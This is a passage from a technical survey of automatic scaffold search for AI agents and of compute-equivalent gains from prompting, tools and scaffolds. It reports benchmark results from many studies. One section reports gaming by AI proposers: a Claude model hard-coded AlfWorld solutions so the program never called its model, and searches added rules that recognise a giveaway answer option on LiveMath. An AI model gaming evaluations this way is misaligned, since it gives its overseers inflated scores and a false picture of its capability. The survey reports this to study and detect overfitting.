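Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The rule fits finance, planning and bug repair, but it fits the other three benchmarks less well. Debate helped a little on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9 percent, and adding an orchestrator lowered scores on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34.4 percent. Their full statistical model also uses the number of tools and measures of coordination. It picked the best design for 87 percent of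 the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. Whether the work divides into independent parts looks like a better guide than the threshold alone.

The size of the budget matters too. Kim and colleagues divided one agent's budget among the whole group, so every message left less for the task. In the experiment where teams of ten agents shared a message board and beat agents working separately, each member had the same 12-hour session it would have had alone, and sharing a finding took little from its own work.

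## Automatic search for better scaffolds

People designed most of the scaffolds compared so far by reading the records of failed runs, guessing at the cause and changing the program. Models now write code well enough to do much of this work. In a scaffold search, which many recent papers call harness optimization or harness evolution, an automatic loop proposes changes to a scaffold, tests them and keeps the ones that help.

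### The loop and its objective

Most searches follow the same steps:

1. The fixed model attempts a set of tasks (the search set) in the current scaffold, and the program saves every score and the full record of every attempt.
2. A proposer, which is a model or an agent, reads these records and looks for the causes of failure.
3. The proposer edits the scaffold. The edit may be one sentence of a prompt or a rewrite of the whole control program.
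4. The fixed model attempts the tasks again in the new version.
5. The program keeps or rejects the edit, repeats the cycle until the budget runs out, and returns the best version.

The records might show that the web shop's coding agent often stops before running the invoice tests. The proposer could then add a check that prevents the agent from finishing until those tests have run, and the next round would show whether the agent repairs more bugs.

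Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the objective as

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ], where x is drawn from X and τ from p_M(H, x)

Here M is the fixed model, H a scaffold, x a task from the distribution X, τ the record of one attempt, and r its score. The search varies only H, looking for the scaffold with the highest expected score.

A search can't test a scaffold on every possible task, so it uses the average score on its search set, which is noisy. Suppose a scaffold always solves 50 of 89 tasks, never solves 15, and solves the other 24 half the time. Its true average is 69.7 percent, but the score from one pass through the tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If a proposer made nine edits that had no effect, the best of the ten versions would still score about 4 points above the true average. An edit can also overfit, meaning that it raises the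 score for a reason that applies only to the search tasks, for example by adding a rule that recognises one of them. The usual safeguard is to measure the final scaffold on held-out tasks, which the search never uses.

### From prompts to whole programs

Early systems searched only over prompts. In *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a programmer declares each step of a program by its inputs and outputs, for instance "question -> answer", and supplies some training questions and a way to score the final answers. A compiler runs the program on the questions, keeps records of the runs that score well, and inserts them into each step's prompt as solved examples, so nobody has to write the intermediate steps by hand. GPT-3.5's score rose from 33 percent with a simple program to 82 percent on grade-school word problems, and from 32 to 46 percent on HotpotQA. Part of the gain came from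 steps that the programmers had chosen for the better programs, such as written reasoning and further searches.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the instructions instead of collecting examples. Its optimizer runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, then shows a model the records, scores and any error messages, and the model suggests a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the optimizer tests it on a separate validation set. It keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation task, and picks the next prompt to revise from among them. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, choosing prompts this way led to an average gain of 12.4 points. Always revising the top-scoring prompt gained only 6.1 points, because the search got stuck refining a single idea.

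One of these prompts belonged to a system that answers questions by searching twice. It began as a one-line request for a search query. The final version explained that the first search often covers only part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

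Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score on held-out test questions from 53.0 to 65.2 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 percent for Qwen3 8B. Reinforcement learning, which changed Qwen's weights, reached an average of 48.9 percent after 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used at most 7,051. Reinforcement learning did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38.0 percent to GEPA's 32.0. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, so their benefit was not limited to the model they were written for.

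Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had already extended the search from prompts to code. In each round, GPT-4 received an archive of earlier agents with their scores and wrote a new agent as a Python function. The new agent then ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists two other systems that use the same cycle, AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong.

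After 30 rounds, the best agent the search had found scored 53.4 percent on multilingual word problems, compared with 39.0 percent for the best hand-designed agent. On a reading test it scored 79.4 out of 100 against 65.8. On a science exam and a broad academic exam the gains were only 3 to 4 points, and the margins of error overlapped. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of those questions, and rearranging its calls could not supply it. The agents also carried over to related tasks. One found on the multilingual problems scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 43.6 percent for the best hand-designed agent. But some of the designs drafted several answers, criticised them and combined the best, so extra inference compute may account for part of the gains.

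### Proposers that read the full record

Most earlier optimizers gave the proposer only scores or short summaries. Lee and colleagues instead save the code, scores and complete records of every scaffold in a folder, and one evaluation can add up to 10 million tokens to it. Their proposer, the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches the folder with ordinary terminal commands. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

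Access to the full records made a large difference on text classification. The proposer's median scaffold scored 34.6 percent on the search tasks when the proposer saw only code and scores, 34.9 percent when it also saw summaries, and 50.0 percent when it had access to the full records. On held-out questions from the same three datasets, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6 percent. ACE, a hand-designed scaffold that builds up notes from labelled examples, scored 40.9 percent and used more than four times as much context. Most of this lead over ACE came from one dataset, in which the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. On nine datasets that the search had never used, the lead shrank to 2.9 points.

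Lee and colleagues also searched for a program that retrieves solved examples for olympiad mathematics. The program they found raised the average score of five models from 34.1 to 38.8 percent, although the search had used only one of them. A standard embedding retriever reached 38.1 percent, so most of the average gain was available without a search. Unlike the new program, however, the standard retriever lowered some models' scores.

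On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues searched for a better scaffold using the same 89 tasks on which they reported results. Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 percent with the scaffold they found, against 74.7 percent with the stronger of the two hand-built scaffolds the search started from, a difference of less than two tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and say they checked the final code for text copied from particular tasks. That check can catch a memorised file name, but it can't show how well the scaffold would do on new tasks.

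Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, made the proposer predict the effect of every edit. Their search starts from a scaffold with only a shell. Prompts, tools, memory and other components are separate files, so the program can undo one edit without touching the rest. With each edit, the proposer lists the failure the edit should fix, the tasks that should start passing and the tasks that might start failing. The next round compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. The proposer cannot change the tests, the model or the reasoning budget.

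Ten rounds of search took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7 to 77.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 71.9 percent. Lin and colleagues then put single components of the final scaffold into the starting one. The memory file alone gave 75.3 percent, the tools alone 73.0, and the system prompt alone 67.4, which is below the starting score. The separate gains added up to more than the full scaffold's gain, because several components made the agent repeat the same final checks.

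The proposer identified in advance 51 percent of the tasks that its edits fixed, about five times as many as random guessing would, but only 11 percent of the tasks that they broke. A search that accepts edits based only on the proposer's reasoning would therefore miss most of the harm. To catch it, the search has to rerun tasks that already worked.

The evidence of transfer is mixed. The final scaffold raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has different tasks, GPT-5.4's score went from 75.2 to 75.6 percent, or two more tasks out of 500, with 12 percent fewer tokens.

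### A test against repeated attempts

A search makes many attempts at every task, and repeated attempts raise scores even when the scaffold stays the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested how much the edits themselves add. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark with 28 of the 89 tasks repaired. All methods started from the same shell-only scaffold and had five attempts per task:

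- parallel sampling, with five separate attempts and an unchanged scaffold;
- sequential refinement, in which each attempt builds on a summary of the one before;
- harness evolution, which used the method of Lin and colleagues to improve one scaffold for all the tasks;
- harness scaling, in which a model edits the scaffold separately for each task between attempts.

In the first experiment, the methods had no access to the tests. With parallel attempts, the model chose one of them, while the other methods used their latest answer or scaffold. In the second experiment, the methods received feedback from the tests, which were also used to identify any successful attempt. The table shows averages over the three models.

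| Method | Without tests | With tests, at least one of five attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt only) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the scaffold unchanged. GPT-5.4's score fell most, from 75.3 to 69.7 percent, probably because it edited the scaffold based on its own unreliable judgement of its work. With tests, five attempts in five successive scaffolds solved fewer tasks than five attempts in the original scaffold. A single attempt in the best evolved scaffold averaged 69.7 percent, only 2.1 points above the original scaffold's score.

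This comparison is somewhat unfair to harness evolution, because parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task, while a better scaffold would keep its advantage with one. The experiment on held-out tasks is therefore more important. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a scaffold, and measured it on the remaining 34. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average score was 63.2 percent before and after.

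With 34 tasks and two runs, the experiment could easily miss a true gain of two or three points. The search was also smaller than the original, with five rounds instead of ten and one attempt per task instead of at least two. Wang and colleagues also switched off a component that brings in ideas from public coding agents, because it might import solutions already fitted to the benchmark. A longer search might have found an improvement, but the result fits the tiny gain that Lin and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. It also makes their 7.3-point gain on the search tasks a poor guide to the gain a user would see on new work.

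### Where editing the scaffold did help

Wang and colleagues got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. They started from VISTA, a scaffold other researchers had built for these games. Each agent had 2,000 actions and could change its scaffold at any point during a game.

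| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own coding scaffold | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA, with no editing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent edits its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent also edits skills, tools and control code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With full editing, Opus 4.8 did better than with the fixed scaffold on 19 of the 25 games, worse on four and equally well on two. The agents wrote small programs, including one that compares two frames of a game and one that records how the game's states connect. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100, but Opus 4.8's score on another fell from 18.5 to 3.6.

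The gains were smaller on five strategy and simulation games from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks. Each agent had 12 hours and started with its vendor's own scaffold. Editing the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues offer three reasons why the games differ from Terminal-Bench. The models still had a lot of room to improve on the games. The games were unfamiliar, so the agents needed tools and notes that nobody had prepared for them. The games also gave detailed feedback throughout, whereas a terminal task usually ends in a pass or fail. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a shell is enough for most of the terminal tasks that current models can solve. That is plausible for GPT-5.4, which scored almost as well with a bare shell as with Codex in Lin and colleagues' runs. It is less convincing for Opus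 4.6, whose leaderboard scores range from 58.0 to 81.8 percent depending on the scaffold.

The experiments can't separate these reasons, and they also used different procedures. On the games, the agent adapted its scaffold to one game, and Wang and colleagues scored it on that same game. The matching procedure on Terminal-Bench, harness scaling, did about as well as sequential refinement. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a scaffold from one game helps with the next. The results therefore provide good evidence that an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar task by building tools as it works, but little evidence about whether a search can produce a generally better scaffold. Room for improvement on the games is also shrinking, since VISTA with the newer Claude Opus 5 gets a perfect score on all 25.

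### What searches learn from their search tasks

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gain on the search tasks into three parts. They compared the starting scaffold H₀ and the evolved scaffold H₁ with two altered versions. One was the starting scaffold with as much inference compute as the evolved one, usually in the form of repeated attempts. The other was the evolved scaffold with any detected shortcuts removed. With S for the score, the parts are

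extra compute = S(H₀ with matched compute) − S(H₀)

overfitting = S(H₁) − S(H₁ without shortcuts)

remainder = S(H₁ without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with matched compute)

The three add up to the whole gain. The remainder is the most that a generally better scaffold could have contributed, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 of them showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of the gain and extra compute for 14 percent. An AI agent looked for the shortcuts and a person reviewed its findings, so the split depends partly on judgement about what counts as a shortcut.

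On the household tasks of AlfWorld, a scaffold search for a model with 0.8 billion weights produced a 503-line program that solved every search task without calling the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the scaffolds, had written into the program where objects are usually found and how to carry out each type of task. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option to the effect that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right choice every time. All three search methods in the study found this pattern. Two of them added an instruction to pick that option, and Meta-Harness added code that recognises it by its wording.

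Testing on held-out questions did not reveal the trick, because they came from the same source and some of them contained the same option. With one evolved scaffold, the 0.8-billion-weight model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. AlfWorld's held-out tasks did not reveal the problem either, because the proposer already had enough information about the benchmark to write rules for tasks it had not seen.

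The 54 percent average depends heavily on these two benchmarks, which supply 13 of the 21 cases. Overfitting accounts for about 85 percent of the gain on them and about 3 percent on the other two. On CREATE, which rewards large and varied sets of ideas, most of the gain came from extra compute. On SWE-bench Verified, most of it was remainder, but a large remainder didn't guarantee transfer. Two Qwen models had SWE-bench gains with no detected overfitting or extra compute, yet on held-out tasks they did worse with the new scaffold than with the starting one. Their gains on the search tasks were fairly small, at 8 and 12.5 points, so luck may have played a part.

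A validation set helps somewhat. When Ding and colleagues used one to choose the final scaffold in 16 Meta-Harness searches, the held-out score improved in 10 and fell in 6.

### Searches that gain on held-out tasks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed the search in *AutoSaddler* to limit overfitting. In each round, the agent attempts a small batch of training tasks. A second agent examines the failures and the scaffold's code, then writes a patch to a prompt, a tool or the control program. If the patch improves results on the same batch, the search tries it on a development set of different tasks. The search also records which tasks the patch fixed and which it broke. The next scaffold can combine parts of several earlier ones.

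The training, development and test tasks came from separate groups. In SWE-bench Pro, for example, one software project supplied the training tasks, two others supplied the development tasks, and three more supplied the test tasks. Park and colleagues also ran GEPA and Meta-Harness on the same test tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 throughout.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Starting scaffold | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
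|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (assistant tasks on a simulated phone) | 300 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 237 | 37.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

The checks against overfitting seem to matter most. Without the development set and the record of fixes and breakages, the GAIA2 score fell to 50.6 percent, below the starting scaffold. This search fixed about as many tasks as the full version but broke more. In one case it added a messaging tool and forced the agent to use it, and the share of previously solved development tasks that now failed rose from 8 to 22 percent.

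AutoSaddler's held-out gains conflict with the average gain of zero that Wang and colleagues found. AutoSaddler's stricter selection may explain much of the difference, because it used its development tasks to guide the whole search, while Wang and colleagues used their validation tasks only to pick among finished scaffolds. The starting points also differed. On Terminal-Bench, a hand-built scaffold already scored 47.5 percent on Park and colleagues' test tasks, so the search recovered what a good engineer could have added and then solved one more of the 40 tasks. GAIA2 is better evidence because it has more tasks and Park and colleagues repeated the search. The second run reached 58.6 percent, still well above the start, but the difference between the runs shows that luck in the search can change the score by several points. The scaffold from the first run also raised the score of Claude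 Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, by 5.6 points.

Park and colleagues did not compare AutoSaddler with repeated attempts at equal cost, and some of its patches can give the agent more steps per task. Wang and colleagues made that comparison, but with a small search and few held-out tasks. A fair test would need an equal-cost comparison, a larger search, several runs of each search, and more held-out tasks that don't share the search tasks' quirks. Someone should also read the winning code, since an average score would not have revealed a program that never calls its model.

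Whether a search costs less than repeated attempts depends on how often people will use the scaffold it produces. Ten rounds of search on 89 tasks, with two attempts per task, take 1,780 attempts, not counting the proposer's own work. The same number would allow four extra attempts at each of 445 new tasks. For a few hundred tasks with reliable tests, repeated attempts are cheaper and safer. A service that handles many thousands of similar requests could recover the cost of a search from a gain of a few points, if the gain holds on requests not used in the search.

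## Gains expressed as multiples of training compute

Tools raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by 44 points on chart reading and by 4 points on *Humanity's Last Exam*. These gains can't be compared directly, because a point may be much harder to gain on the exam. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute.

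### Converting a score into compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a plain model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new score p*.
3. Find C′, the training compute at which a plain model would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers strike the best balance between the size of each model and the amount of text they train it on.

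Common estimates put the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 at about a 10-fold increase in effective compute. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from Redwood Research, suggests that such an increase may be worth roughly one standard deviation among human test-takers. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations above GPT-3.5 on the SAT and 1.4 above it on the verbal part of the GRE.

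The third step is the difficult one, because it calls for training the larger plain model, which an enhancement makes unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers rather than running experiments. Where a small enhanced model beat a large plain one, they took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. In other cases, they assumed a simple relation between compute and score and calculated C′ from it.

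In a test of verification on the GSM8K word problems, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a trained grader picked one. This beat a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 that had the same practice problems but no grader. OpenAI trained all GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and 175 divided by 6.7 (the small model's size in billions before rounding) is 26. Because the small model won, verification was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The saving applies only to training. Verification uses about 200 times the inference compute of a single answer, so if inference compute is also proportional to size, the small model with its grader uses nearly eight times as much per problem as the large one.

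The other kind of estimate appears in a refinement of the same method, which trains the grader on human judgements of every step in a solution (process feedback) instead of only on whether the final answer is right. This raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher than the small one with the older kind of grader. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 8/20 of that distance on the logarithmic scale:

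C′/C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Small errors in the score greatly change the compute multiple. A 6-point gain would have given a multiple of 5, and a 10-point gain a multiple of 14.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain between 5 and 30 on the benchmarks where an enhancement is relevant. The individual estimates vary much more:

| Enhancement | Weights | Estimated compute-equivalent gain |
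|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Fixed | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2 on two other tests |
| Chain of thought | Fixed | Above 9 on several benchmarks; 1.2 to 2 on most tests with later models |
| LATS agent | Fixed | Above 10 on HumanEval; about 400 on HotpotQA, from two data points |
| Toolformer | Trained | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; above 7 on question answering; none on translation |
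| WebGPT | Trained | About 13 on long answers; above 220 on TruthfulQA when combined with best-of-n |
| Memory retrieval | Trained | 43 on one collection of text; 8 to 17 on a second; almost none on two others |
| Verification | Trained grader | Above 26 on GSM8K |
| Process feedback | Trained grader | About 8, compared with an ordinary grader |
| AlphaCode's training and selection methods | Trained | About 6 on programming contests |
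| Practice on self-written puzzles | Trained | Above 22 on programming puzzles |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | Trained | About 10 on a range of benchmarks |
| Data cleaning | Trained | About 5 on general science; above 67 on harder mathematics |
| InstructGPT | Trained | Above 3,900 on following instructions; above 130 on three other tests; little or none on many |

The LATS estimate is the only one for a full agent with fixed weights, and it is shaky. It rests on GPT-3.5 with tree search beating GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, at about 80 times the inference cost. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) later put the cost at about 168 times, which the LATS developers confirmed. It also lists four published scores for plain GPT-4: 67, 80, 82 and 87 percent. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9 percent, so whether it beat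 GPT-4 depends on which GPT-4 score one uses. The factor of 10 in training compute is itself an outside estimate.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, also improved with repeated attempts and no change to its weights. Its 300-million-parameter model, with a million samples per problem, beat its 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so taking 1,000 times as many samples helped more than a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Each sample from the small model takes about 1/31 as much compute, so it still used some 30 times as much inference compute per problem.

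### Where the unit misleads

Several choices behind these figures push them upward. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well, and they are more likely to include a larger plain model for comparison if their method beats it. When a benchmark offered several pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest gain.

Poorly trained comparison models also inflate the estimates. The original figure for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have scored higher without written steps. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion weights, which were probably better trained. On seven of eight datasets, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 times the training compute, though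 those datasets also contained less mathematics, where written steps help most. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. The formula failed because the larger model had scored below the smaller one without chain of thought.

A very high figure often means that extra training does little for the benchmark. Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on science papers, combined that training with a majority vote. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the plain models' scores and obtained these gains:

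| | MATH | University science problems | GSM8K | MMLU, science subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Training and majority vote | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |
| Vote alone (second row divided by first) | about 700 | 36 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Majority voting, the part that needs no change to the weights, appears to be worth between 1.2 and about 700 times the training compute. PaLM's score on MATH rose slowly with model size, so each point gained on that benchmark converts into a very large amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute this to the assumption of a straight-line trend. The few-shot estimate may have a similar weakness, since a larger model can't guess the expected format from an unclear prompt either.

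On some tasks, the gain can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute. A bare model can't browse a website or run a command, so its score stays at zero however much compute its developer spends, and no C′ exists. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access, which would probably still do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result. It proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can do things that are impossible for any model in a class that answers after only a short chain of thought. In its experiments, models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size performed worse than it, though larger ones could narrow or close the gap.

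The gain also depends on the size of the model. Suppose a plain model scores 30 with 10 units of training compute and 40 with 100, while the enhanced model scores 25 with one unit and 40 with 10. At 10 units, the enhancement is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, because the plain model needs 100 units to match the enhanced model's score. The gain can also be defined by how little compute the enhanced model needs to match the plain model's 30. If its score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, it needs 2.15 units, which is only 4.6 times less than the plain model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that both definitions are valid and that they give different results whenever an enhancement changes how fast scores rise with compute.

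Research on training methods faces the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), so that the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. In one example from that work, which Epoch AI discusses in its newsletter, switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. A scaffold's gain measured on GPT-3 could be just as far off for a 2026 model.

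### Why separate gains don't multiply

The gains from few-shot prompting (26), chain of thought (9) and the agent (10) can't simply be multiplied to give a combined factor of more than 2,000. They come from different benchmarks, and there may be no single task on which all three hold. The enhancements also overlap. If solved examples and a better control program both prevent the same formatting error, adding the second does nothing more to reduce that error. Lin and colleagues saw this overlap in the components of their evolved scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suspected strongly diminishing returns from combining enhancements, but found too few papers that tested them both separately and together.

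Lifland and colleagues tried to allow for the overlap. They worked with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, and wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model might become over time. They sorted the enhancements into five groups, guessed a total gain for each on an "average task", and combined the totals with the formula

total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

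where C₀ is the largest group total, C₁ the next largest and so on. Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before it, so every further group counts for less. By late 2023 their group totals were 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give about 860 million.

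The 0.6 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.3 the total would be about 1,200, and with 0.8 about 2.4 million. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the total had grown about tenfold a year, with a range of 4 to 40 depending on the constant. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. In their trend, inference compute grows along with the gains, which exaggerates progress at a fixed budget, although they also expected to have missed some enhancements. Much of the total comes from further training, so it is a poor estimate of the gains for a model whose weights can't change.

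They also doubted that such a trend could continue for long on one model. In their example, no enhancement would realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so its gain on that task must be less than 10,000-fold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise calls it unlikely that enhancements could let a model skip several generations of growth in training compute. A 26-fold or even 100-fold gain on one benchmark is compatible with this, because extra training improves a model at almost everything, while most enhancements help with a narrow range of tasks. Lifland and colleagues recommended that later work focus on raw performance and treat the compute-equivalent gain with caution.

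### Measured gains for agents

In early 2024, METR measured the raw performance of different versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks it had put together, which ranged from repairing servers to answering science questions with a web browser. With METR's simplest scaffold, the model solved 5 percent of the tasks straight after pre-training and 30 percent after OpenAI's further training. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a grader that chose among eight possible actions at every step, which raised the score to 38 percent. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the last gain was not statistically significant.

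The 26-point gain from OpenAI's training (METR's figure, before rounding) was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. If that difference represents a tenfold increase in compute, METR's own 8-point gain converts to 10^(8/26), or about a factor of 2. This rough estimate is far below most of the 2023 estimates. It applies to a model that had already learned to follow instructions and use tools, as current models have. The grader was a fine-tuned copy of the model, so even this small gain did not come entirely from fixed weights.

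METR tried a limited set of techniques and expected that a good deal of room for improvement remained, so its result is not an upper limit. It also picked some tasks that a related agent had already completed, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. On the same tasks, two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

More recent estimates mostly concern training. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calculated that early reasoning models' gains over GPT-4o on three science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to roughly a factor of 10 in training compute. Those gains required training, so a fixed GPT-4o could not get them from a prompt. For all improvements in training methods and data, a guess published in the Epoch AI newsletter is a factor of 10 a year, with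 an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1 to 300 a year. None fully captures the later stages of training, because developers release too little information about how much compute those stages use.

A controlled experiment would avoid many of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* added individual training improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and measured how much more compute the model needed to do equally well without them. Repeating this for a scaffold would be much more expensive, because it would require a series of models trained in the same way, all capable enough to work as agents.

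### Small models with tuned scaffolds against larger models

Many recent papers compare a small model in a tuned scaffold directly with a larger one, without converting the gain into a multiple of training compute. Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) did this in *SkillOpt-Lite*, using SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. They used automatic searches to improve an instruction document for the model and then the scaffold's code as well.

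| What the search improved | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.5 | Lead of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 37.4% | 7.5 points |
| Instructions, with an older method (SkillOpt) | 51.6% | 76.2% | 24.6 points |
| Instructions, with SkillOpt-Lite | 66.2% | 79.7% | 13.5 points |
| Instructions and scaffold code | 77.6% | 85.8% | 8.2 points |

Shen and colleagues emphasise that the small model's best score, 77.6 percent, beats the 76.2 percent GPT-5.5 gets with the older method. But the small model scores higher only because it has a better scaffold. When both models get the full search, GPT-5.5 leads by 8.2 points, slightly more than before any search. Part of the improvement came from fixing a fault in both models, which tended to repeat themselves after a failed tool call. The new scaffold detects the repetition and retries with a lower reasoning setting. SpreadsheetBench is also a favourable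 case, since Shen and colleagues chose it after finding that scaffold changes made little difference on most of their six benchmarks.

Their paper reports a similar result on LiveMath, where GPT-5.4-nano with SkillOpt-Lite scored 55.7 percent, slightly above the 54.0 percent that GPT-5.4 scored with the older method. GPT-5.4 reached 66.0 percent with SkillOpt-Lite. Ding and colleagues found that searches on this multiple-choice test learn to recognise a giveaway option, so some of the small model's gain may have nothing to do with mathematics.

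Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, using seven office and programming tasks. An automatic search adapted the scaffold separately for each task and each of three small open models. The table gives scores on held-out examples before and after the search, next to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose scaffold.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Ministral 3 8B |
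|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance records | 96.5% | 91.7 → 95.7% | 23.7 → 73.7% | 0.2 → 63.3% |
| Budget approval | 97.3% | 75.0 → 98.3% | 61.0 → 79.3% | 28.8 → 53.7% |
| Stock alerts | 86.7% | 5.0 → 58.9% | 9.4 → 96.7% | 0.0 → 0.0% |
| Sensor anomalies | 98.9% | 5.0 → 99.4% | 1.1 → 93.9% | 0.0 → 0.0% |
| Writing website tests | 85.7% | 9.9 → 98.1% | 31.4 → 93.6% | 0.4 → 22.3% |
| Managing a shop website | 76.7% | 1.1 → 45.6% | 1.1 → 24.4% | 5.6 → 5.6% |
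| Restructuring code | 86.1% | 32.2 → 65.0% | 60.6 → 62.2% | 31.7 → 30.0% |
| Average | 89.7% | 31.4 → 80.2% | 26.9 → 74.8% | 9.5 → 25.0% |

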